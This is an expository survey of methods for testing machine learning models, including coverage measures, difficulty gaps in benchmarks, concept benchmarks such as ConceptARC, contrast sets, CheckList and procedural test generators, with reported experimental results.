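A rotated picture counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of feature values never occurred among the upright digits. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the 8,317 covered pictures but only 18% of the 1,683 uncovered ones.

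| Rotation | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Test pairs missing from upright digits | Upright pairs missing from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

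Uncovered pictures were harder at every angle, so the method picks out difficult test items. The combinations also mattered, because when the researchers instead set aside every picture in any map region that contained an uncovered one, the gap shrank to 55% against 39% at 45 degrees and reversed at 75 and 90 degrees.

However, the network's accuracy also fell on covered pictures, from 96% at 15 degrees to 21% at 90 degrees. Coverage therefore did not explain most of the drop, and an evaluator could not have assumed that the network would be accurate on covered pictures.

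In the last two columns, the share of the test's combinations that were missing from training hardly changed as the network's accuracy fell, although this is the measure an evaluator would naturally check. Only the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated pictures, rose steadily.

### Whether coverage tracks error

The digit experiment was partly a reply to critics of neuron coverage. In its simplest form, this measure of a test is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test item. It borrows from software testing, where testers commonly check how much of a program's code their tests have run.

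Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the analogy fails. Measures of this kind divide the space of possible inputs very finely. Li and colleagues found that natural inputs are sparse in that space, while adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network fail, are almost everywhere. They thought the search for adversarial inputs had probably found the faults that earlier studies credited to high coverage. In their preliminary experiments, coverage also failed to track errors on natural inputs. *NPC* (2022) summarises this result as showing that the measures could not distinguish between test sets of the same size with different error rates.

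Cody and colleagues replied that set-difference coverage avoids the first problem because it compares only two sets of natural inputs and leaves out the vast space of unnatural ones. They also said their digit results "clearly falsify" the finding that coverage does not track error.

That goes too far, because Li and colleagues had tested measures of activity inside networks, whereas the digit experiment used features of the pictures. The new result also depended on one feature, the map region. Cody and colleagues report that without it, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the other features barely change when a digit is rotated. Their experiment shows that coverage can track error if someone finds a feature that changes with whatever makes the items hard.

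Evidence from other datasets is mixed. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) compared the set-difference coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified test items in six datasets, including measurements of wines, rice grains and tumours. They took a larger difference between the two groups as a sign that coverage could anticipate errors. They found a difference in almost every case, but its size varied a lot between datasets. Part of the difference may come from group size, since a small group of wrong answers will lack more of the training combinations than a large group of right ones, whatever the items are like.

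More recent work on neuron coverage supports the critics. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of the metric on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise added, so coverage seemed to respond to novelty in general. It was better at measuring variety, rising with the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the range of categories they came from in 30.

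Some neuron-coverage measures also lack basic properties of t-way coverage. Adding an item to a test can never lower its t-way coverage, and the order of the items doesn't affect it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) found that NLC, a leading measure based on how neurons' outputs vary together, has neither property. With NLC, an evaluator could improve a test by adding items and see its reported coverage fall.

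### Gaps along a scale of difficulty

Difficulty is a feature that every item has, whatever its subject. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place all of a benchmark's items on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's expected score on items of difficulty z, its benchmark score is

S = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i. The items' positions therefore decide how much each level of difficulty counts. In the language of measure theory, the benchmark is an empirical measure, with a weight of 1/n at each item's difficulty.

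To estimate difficulty, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model j solves item i is

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 language models of very different abilities up to 32 times on each item, estimated the abilities and difficulties together, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

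Sun and colleagues then looked at two problems. The first is that a benchmark may give the wrong weight to some levels of difficulty. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy questions will make them look alike. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's distribution of difficulties and the one an evaluator cares about. They prove that if the difference between two models' scores changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the mismatch can distort the measured difference by at most L times that distance. When evaluators have no target distribution in mind, they recommend spreading questions evenly over the difficulty scale, which they prove gives the best worst-case guarantee.

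The second problem is gaps. Suppose a training run improves a model only on items with difficulties between 0.40 and 0.55, and the benchmark has none in that range. The score will stay the same no matter how many times the benchmark is run. By the largest-gap theorem, if an improvement covers a stretch of the difficulty scale no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on the benchmark can detect it better than chance. A wider stretch must contain at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

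Of 25 popular benchmarks, ten differed from an even spread by at least 0.10, and eight had a largest gap of at least 0.10. The examples below show that these two problems are separate.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
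| AMC23 (mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (mathematics competition) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

ScienceQA has the most items and its largest gap is small, but its mismatch is the worst of all 25. Some benchmarks have large gaps mainly because they have few items. Thirty difficulties drawn at random from an even distribution would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, and the largest gaps in the study's three AIME sets ranged from 0.119 to 0.179. HumanEval's largest gap is nearly five times what chance would produce with 164 items, so the number of items does not explain it.

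To fill gaps, Sun and colleagues built a program called BenchFill. It takes existing items whose difficulty is close to the middle of a gap and has a language model rewrite them. It then tests the original models on the rewritten items to estimate their difficulty, and uses the items closest to the middle of the gap to start another round. After up to eight rounds, it proposes the closest valid item, which a person reviews.

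The researchers tried BenchFill on eight benchmarks, adding three items to each. This reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The researchers also released larger versions of four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME24, which grew from 30 items to 50.

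BenchFill makes a benchmark better at measuring progress, but only along one dimension, difficulty. Two items can be equally difficult for different reasons. Because BenchFill keeps the style of the original questions, an expanded AIME would probably still be a poor measure of arithmetic with large numbers. The difficulty estimates also depend on the models used to make them, and using a single scale means assuming that models broadly agree on which items are hard.

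### Even spread and independent scores

Researchers also use "coverage" for two quite different quantities. One is how evenly a benchmark's questions are spread over a list of skills. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, present FLAME, a system that uses language models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks. The books' chapters supply a list of N competencies. If pᵢ is the share of questions on competency i, coverage is the normalised entropy

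−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N,

which is 1 when every competency has the same number of questions and 0 when all the questions are about one of them.

FLAME's 970 questions on machine learning scored 0.98. The 85 relevant questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, scored 0.81, and 21 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, scored 0.68. The comparison is biased towards FLAME, because its questions and the list of competencies came from the same books, and 21 questions can cover at most 21 competencies. FLAME's even spread still helped show, for example, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but differed considerably on online and sequential learning.

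Entropy can rank benchmarks differently from a count of the competencies they include. With four competencies, a benchmark that devotes 97% of its questions to one and 1% to each of the others includes them all but scores 0.12. A benchmark spread evenly over nine of ten competencies scores 0.95 even though it omits one. An evaluator who needs to know which competencies are missing should therefore check the counts.

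Coverage can also mean how much independent information a group of benchmarks provides. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, borrows from stereology, the study of how to infer the shape of a solid body from slices or projections. Each benchmark is like one view of a model's abilities, and two benchmarks that always rank models alike are nearly the same view. To count the different views, Wang takes the correlations between k benchmarks' scores and calculates the effective dimension

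d = k² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The result is k if the scores are all uncorrelated and 1 if they all move together. For three benchmarks, two of them perfectly correlated and the third unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, so d = 9/5 = 1.8.

Three leaderboards had between 6 and 12 benchmarks each, and among the better half of their models, d was only 2.86 to 4.80. On the leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, seven were enough for 90% coverage by this measure. Choosing different benchmarks could still change the winner, because when Wang split those 12 into two random halves 500 times, the top model differed between the halves in 92% of cases.

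This measure depends on the models as well as the benchmarks. For the same 12 benchmarks, d was 2.11 across all 295 models and 4.80 across the top 148, because the difference between weak and strong models dominates the full group's results. The measure also misses any ability that none of the benchmarks tests. The 90% is a share of the information in the 12 existing benchmarks, so seven of them could contain most of it even if all 12 miss the situations that matter to a user.

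### The choice of features

All of these measures except neuron coverage, which counts parts of the network itself, require someone to decide what to count. The argument for coverage is weakest here, because a test can fully cover a poorly chosen list of features and still miss the situations in which a system fails.

If Cody and colleagues had used only the digit, its loop and its brightness as features in the digit experiment, upright digits would have seemed to cover sideways ones almost completely, even though the network's accuracy fell from 99% to 17% on the sideways digits. Similarly, someone listing the features of horse photographs would think of the animal's colour, its pose and the lighting, but probably not of a copyright watermark in the corner.

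Coverage also depends on how the features are divided. The 25 pairwise tests in Wan and Wang's experiment cover 100% of pairs when the type and strength of each distortion are separate features. If each kind of distorted picture and each kind of altered question counts as a single value, there are 400 pairs, and the same 25 tests cover 6% of them. A coverage figure therefore means very little without the list of features used to calculate it.

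Published benchmarks often have gaps that are not apparent from their descriptions. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, point out that a benchmark for poetry may contain no haiku. When they searched more than 20 groups of benchmarks for programming questions, they found far fewer for Go than for Python, so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect ability in Python.

One response is to let experts make the list. For FLAME, a specialist chose the textbooks and checked the competencies drawn from their chapters, which took only a few hours. The result is public, so other specialists can object to it. But Islam and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark inherits the books' perspectives and biases. Textbook authors also arrange chapters to suit students, so the divisions may have little to do with where language models go wrong.

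Diddee and colleagues let the people who will use the system list the aspects to test. A user types in a use, such as writing functions in Go, and a search tool finds matching questions among tens of thousands of existing ones. This helps because two users may mean different things by "coding ability". The tool can show that there are few relevant questions, but someone still has to write the missing ones, and users can search only for aspects they have thought of.

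Another possibility is to learn the features from data. Cody and Freeman used metric learning, which transforms the data so that items of the same class lie close together and items of different classes further apart. They compared the learned features with the original ones in 18 cases, covering six datasets and combinations of two, three and four values. The learned features separated right from wrong answers better in ten cases, equally well in five, and worse in three, all of which used the rice data. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because they count the best of three learning techniques in each case and Cody and Freeman let the techniques use the test items and their labels.

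Learned features have practical drawbacks too. A region on an autoencoder's map has no obvious meaning, so a builder cannot easily write new items for it. The method also works only on data that someone has collected, so it cannot show that night matters if there are no photographs of trucks at night.

Past failures can also guide the list. In software testing, researchers read error reports to learn which combinations mattered. Wan and Wang's learned order applies the same idea to machine learning. For three of the four models, it beat every method that ignored past results. For the fourth, its advantage over starting with the strongest distortions was too small to distinguish from chance. The approach works best when a new system fails in the same places as older ones.

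Builders can reduce the risk by listing many features. The number of tests needed to cover every pair of feature values grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding a feature that may not matter requires few extra items. Labelling or controlling each feature usually takes more work, and a longer list still won't include a feature that nobody suspects.

The objection also applies to random splits. People who collect a dataset decide which situations go into it by choosing which websites and dates to draw from, but they rarely write these decisions down. With an explicit list, a critic can name a missing feature, sort the test items by it and check whether the error rate changes.

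## Tasks built to test one concept or behaviour

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argue that anyone testing for understanding should deliberately vary the concept each item depends on. They point out that chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs are all barriers. Someone who understands the concept can recognise it in any of these forms, so a person who solves one problem about barriers can probably solve others. People tend to expect the same of a machine, but it may have solved the first problem by a shortcut.

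The benchmark's builder lists the concepts a system should know, then writes a group of questions for each, using the concept in many different ways. This drops both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The questions may come from a different distribution than the training data, because the builder looks for new uses of the concept, and the questions in a group are not independent, because they are all variations on one idea. The score is therefore evidence of how well a system can apply a concept in new situations, rather than an estimate of its average performance on naturally occurring inputs.

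### Sameness and progression in RAVEN

Odouard and Mitchell tried the method on RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known kind of IQ test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three table of geometric figures with one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight choices. In one puzzle, the polygons gain sides along each row while their size and shade stay the same, so the answer is the polygon that continues the pattern in the last row.

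People average 84% on RAVEN's test puzzles, and by 2022 several neural networks had done better. Odouard and Mitchell trained two published networks, MRNet and SCL, on 30,000 of the puzzles and tested them on 10,000 others. (RAVEN's answer choices had a flaw that let some networks pick the right one without seeing the puzzle, but these two score each choice separately and could not exploit it.)

They then made 290 new puzzles by hand. In the 210 sameness puzzles, something stays constant along each row, such as the colour, the number of objects, or the match between an outer shape and the shape inside it. In the 80 progression puzzles, something increases or decreases steadily, such as the size of the outer shape.

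| Network | RAVEN test puzzles | Sameness | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

The drops of 21 to 29 points are much larger than sampling error would produce with this many puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell show four of the sameness puzzles. Both networks solved the one in which every attribute stayed constant and the one in which colour stayed constant. Both failed the one in which number and shape stayed constant and the one in which the inner shape matched the outer shape.

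This weakness did not show up on the held-out RAVEN puzzles. But the new puzzles may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the two concepts. Odouard and Mitchell expected people to find them fairly easy but had not yet tested anyone.

### From ARC to ConceptARC

Their other example used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed by hand and introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input is a set of coloured stripes and the output is the colour of the topmost stripe. There are no answer choices, so the solver must produce every cell of the output.

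Odouard and Mitchell tested the program that had come second in a 2020 ARC competition, where it solved 19% of the hidden puzzles with three guesses at each. They wrote 14 variations on the concept "top and bottom", such as extracting the topmost object or moving an object below a stripe, and 12 on "boundary". The program solved four of the first group (29%) and one of the second (8%). They offered these results only as an illustration, and the samples are too small to compare the concepts. A program with a 19% chance of solving each puzzle would solve four or more of 14 about 27% of the time, and one or none of 12 about 30% of the time.

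*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) applied the idea on a larger scale. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "copy", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 test inputs. The tasks for each concept vary, as three of those on sameness show. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not.

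ConceptARC's tasks are deliberately easier than ARC's, because scores on a very hard benchmark are all close to zero, which hides differences between systems. The winner and runner-up of the 2020 ARC competition solved 21% and 19% of the competition's puzzles, but just over 50% and about 28% of the ConceptARC inputs.

This time, the researchers also tested 415 people. With three guesses, people solved 91% of the inputs overall, and 83% to 97% depending on the concept. The winning program solved from 23% on "copy" to 77% on "extend to boundary". OpenAI's GPT-4, the only language model they tested, solved at most 25% overall. Some of its failures were due to the prompt. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and one solved example, and its score rose to 33%.

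Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledged that a few tasks can be solved by shortcuts, such as copying the input. They argued that no shortcut is likely to work on most of the tasks in a group, so a high score across the group would be good evidence that the solver has grasped the concept.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked this by asking models to state the rule they had found as well as draw the grid. In psychology, performance is what someone does on a test, which can overstate or understate their competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

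They tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. On the first attempt, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right. People, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73% right on their first attempt. (The earlier figure of 91% allowed three.)

The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the task was built around. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. In one task, for example, the top and bottom objects disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that encoded their colour, and remove the first two. This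 rule fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid for the test input.

An unintended rule can also produce the correct grid. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, put their numbers in order and take the second, which happened to be the correct colour.

The table shows the rules behind correct grids only. "With Python" means that the model could write and run code.

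| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Many people gave unclear rules or none. Of the human rules that Beger and colleagues could classify, 91.1% were intended, 3.9% unintended and 5.0% incorrect.

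These figures reverse the order of o3 and people, putting people ahead. Without Python, o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule for about 53% of the test inputs. People did so for about 67% if their unclassified rules were intended as often as their classified ones, and 54% if none of the unclassified rules was intended. People therefore lead by between 1 and 14 points, probably towards the upper end.

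Classifying the rules involves judgement. When four annotators independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%. Over three runs, a model's rule stayed in the same class for only a little more than half of the test inputs, although the overall percentages hardly changed. A stated rule might also differ from the process that produced the grid, but the two matched in over 90% of cases.

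Varying the concept protected less against shortcuts than Moskvichev and colleagues had hoped. The models' unintended rules often used the same few general techniques, such as drawing a box around a shape, checking which cells touch, or tracing a path to the edge of the grid. A model can adapt these techniques to many tasks without using the concept the tasks share.

Unintended rules were most common for "top and bottom 3D", in which shapes overlap and the solver must work out which is on top. When the models worked from text, 71% of their rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended. In one of these tasks, Claude's rule was to find the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. The rule identified the bottom shape in every demonstration and would have worked on the other test inputs too.

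### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Beger and colleagues do not count a rule as an error if it fits every demonstration. Many rules fit any handful of examples, and the solver isn't instructed to prefer the one the puzzle's designer had in mind.

The difference matters when someone uses the score to predict what a model will do next. Claude's rule about the bottom shape would fail on a similar task in which that shape filled more of its box than the others. Benchmark builders can test for this by adding inputs on which the intended rule and the likely shortcut give different answers. If a model still produces the right grids on them, its odd description of the rule matters much less.

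People might also use number patterns if they saw the grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues answer that they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score, and that this inference fails whatever people would do with numbers.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment that didn't rely on stated rules. They took the public test puzzles from ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Over two runs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC and from 22–23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so harder concepts can't explain the drop. They attribute it to training on ARC puzzles in the usual number format, though unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to process.

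When the models saw ConceptARC's grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply. o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without Python and 29.2% with it, while Claude got 6.9% and Gemini 5.8% with Python. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts when they worked from images, although it overstated it when they worked from text.

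### Other reasons a task can be hard

A score for a concept also depends on everything else a task requires. In "count" tasks, where the output is often a short row of cells, o3 with Python got 80% right from text, while people got 61%. In "clean up" tasks, where the solver removes stray cells and reproduces the rest of the grid, o3 got 47% and people got 89%. Some of the difference between o3's two scores probably comes from the amount of output, so the scores may overstate how much better o3 is at counting than at telling an object from noise. A solver that gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 100-cell grid without a mistake only 61% of the time.

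The required format can also affect measured accuracy. Without Python, Claude's accuracy on text was 60.2% when the researchers accepted only the format they had requested and 72.5% when they also accepted others.

Testing people on the same items helps to separate these causes. If people find the variations as easy as the original items, the variations are probably not harder in some general way. But human scores also depend on the test conditions. On ConceptARC, people scored 91% with three guesses and 73% with one. The study excluded 67 of its 482 participants for failing very simple tasks or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. The "count" and "clean up" results also show that a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

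Another objection, made in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), is that ARC tests reasoning about visual and spatial relations, which differs from the abstraction needed to understand justice or entropy. The same applies to ConceptARC. Odouard and Mitchell's argument began with a concept that covers both fences and tariffs, but every ConceptARC task uses a small coloured grid. A solver could master "inside and outside" on these grids and still not understand what it means to be inside a budget.

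Contamination is a further problem for recent models because ConceptARC's tasks have been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new tasks.

### Contrast sets

Researchers in language processing had already developed a way to write test items on which a shortcut and the intended ability lead to different answers. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed making a small edit to an ordinary test item so that the right answer changes.

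One of their items is the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders." A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, should link "with" to "talks", since the talks are with the commanders. In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it should link "with" to "demanded". The first four words are identical, so a parser that always links "with" to the same word will get one of the two sentences wrong.

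For an original item x with answer y, a contrast set C(x) is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where d measures how different two items are and ε is a small limit. The edited items usually have a different answer, so y′ ≠ y. Gardner and colleagues did not define d for language and left experts to judge what counts as a small change. They also introduced contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

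Filling every gap in a dataset is impossible, so a contrast set covers only cases close to items already collected. It can show that a model ignores an important word, but it does not test situations far from the original data.

Experts on ten datasets, usually the datasets' creators, wrote contrast sets for them without looking at any model's answers. Most items took one to three minutes to write. The models they tested, among the best at the time, all scored lower on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

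To check whether the edited items were simply harder, some of the researchers took tests on four of the datasets. They answered at least 100 original items and an edited version of each, and none of them answered items they had written. The table gives the scores.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (opinions in film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
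| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (working out who a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People's scores fell much less than the models' on all four. On Quoref, however, people lost 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's loss, so some of the edited items may have been harder for everyone.

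Contrast consistency needs careful interpretation because it requires a model to get several items right at once. On IMDb, the model's consistency was 77.8%, close to the 79% or so expected if its mistakes on the original and edited reviews were unrelated, so consistency adds little to the two accuracy scores.

Consistency adds much more for the parser, which got 64.7% of the original links right and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its mistakes had been unrelated, it would have got both sentences right in about 30% of the pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It therefore got exactly one right in about 76% of the pairs, as it would if it usually kept the same link whatever came after "with". The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test set, where sentences that differ only in this way would almost never appear together.

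Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes has handled the few edits someone thought of, out of a vast number of possible ones.

### CheckList

Contrast sets start from a dataset, but CheckList, the method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), starts from a list of capabilities. It borrows from software testing the practice of checking what a program does without looking at its code. The tester draws up a grid with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test, then tries to fill the cells. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events and tolerance of typing errors.

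The table shows the three types of test, with examples from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates are for a commercial Google system in 2019.

| Test type | What should happen | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The system labels a simple sentence correctly | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 90.4% |
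| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the answer the same | Replace one place name in a tweet with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change moves the answer in a known direction, if at all | Adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

Testers can produce many sentences from one template. To test negation, they might use "I NEGATION VERB the THING", filling NEGATION with phrases such as "didn't" or "can't say I", VERB with words such as "love" or "like", and THING with words such as "food" or "flight". With ten entries for each slot, the template gives 1,000 sentences.

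Invariance and directional tests don't require known correct answers, so testers can run them on any text they have. But they can't replace minimum functionality tests, because a system that calls every text neutral would pass them all. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes an easy algebra problem that the language model Qwen3-8B got wrong, even though it gave the same answer to all seven rewordings of the problem.

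The negation results also show how a dataset can include a feature without testing it properly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews. On held-out reviews that contained a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. An evaluator who only checked accuracy on the reviews with negations would have missed this weakness. Film reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often get the answer right without understanding the negation.

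Some of the failures come from the training labels. BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6% and 81.8% of tests with plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". The reviews they were trained on were labelled only positive or negative, so they had never learned to give a neutral answer.

Google's 90.4% also applies to only one kind of sentence, and the tests give no information about how often customers write such sentences.

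Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the grid helps people find faults. They gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group worked unaided, another received the list of capabilities, and the third received both the list and the template tools. The figures are averages per person, and the last row counts faults that participants rated as at least worth investigating.

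| | Unaided | With the list | With the list and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but helped people find less than one extra fault each, on average. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only six people, but the pattern supports writing down the features of a problem space before collecting items.

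Working from a list of capabilities can also lead people to extend it. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment system spent about five hours with CheckList and found many faults they had not known about, even though they already had their own tests for negation and other features. They also thought of capabilities missing from the original list, such as handling texts of different lengths.

### Newer tests for language models

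*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to much stronger models. Its 544 published prompts are easy for people and are arranged in families of four closely related ones. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across a family.

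As with contrast consistency, much of this drop comes from requiring several right answers at once. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would get four prompts in a row right about 89% of the time. The stricter measure is useful when a model must be reliable every time, but a low score does not by itself show that the model lacks a concept.

CheckList's users have to decide which behaviours to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the behaviours from the safety claims that developers publish about their models. Its method, LEST, picks out the claims that prompts can test and matches each one to existing benchmark prompts. It then alters the prompts and looks for replies that contradict the claim. This makes it easy to see which claims have a test, but behaviours that the developer never mentions are not tested.

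Scoring is also harder than it was for sentiment labels, because chatbots write long, free-form answers. Testers often use another language model as the grader, but such graders have biases, including a tendency to score longer answers higher. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026), which builds on CheckList, therefore combines model graders with fixed checks, human judgement and repeated runs.

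Language models can write the test items too. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model edits a multiple-choice question just enough to make all the original options wrong, then adds "None of the above" as the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues had advised leaving such edits to experts, arguing that a program usually has to be able to do the task already before it can make an edit that changes the answer. If the editing model mistakenly leaves one of the old options right, a tested model that chooses it will be marked wrong.

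## Generating test items by program

Writing test items by hand takes time, and public items can end up in training data. A procedural generator is a program that can make new items and their answers whenever a test needs them.

### A small generator

GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, includes one about a toy collection with 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the solver has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. The table shows a generator for problems of this kind, with number ranges proposed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts).

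| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Parameters | A name; x blocks (4–40), y animals (1–20), z rings (1–20), b balls (4–40) |
| Constraint | The total, T = x + y + z + b, is at most 100 |
| Text | "[Name] has x blocks, y stuffed animals and z rings. A new tube of balls brings the total to T toys. How many balls were in the tube?" |
| Answer | b = T − x − y − z |
| Feature labels | Number of steps (3), size of the total, whether the sums involve carrying |

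The program draws the four numbers at random, discards any draw that breaks the constraint, and fills in the text. It picks the number of balls before composing the question, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. Working backwards like this often makes generators easier to write than solvers. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides generators for all 400 training puzzles in ARC. Most were easier to write than solvers, since the programmer can draw the finished output and hide parts of it to make the input.

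A model that has memorised the original toy problem's answer, 14, cannot get the new versions right by repeating it. The builder also controls the features, so they can produce equal numbers of problems with and without carrying, or include every pair of feature values to reach full two-way coverage. With photographs, someone would have to find an example of each combination.

This generator can produce about 539,000 different number combinations, but every problem takes the same three steps to solve. The generated problems test whether a model can handle new numbers in a familiar problem, which is a much narrower skill than school arithmetic.

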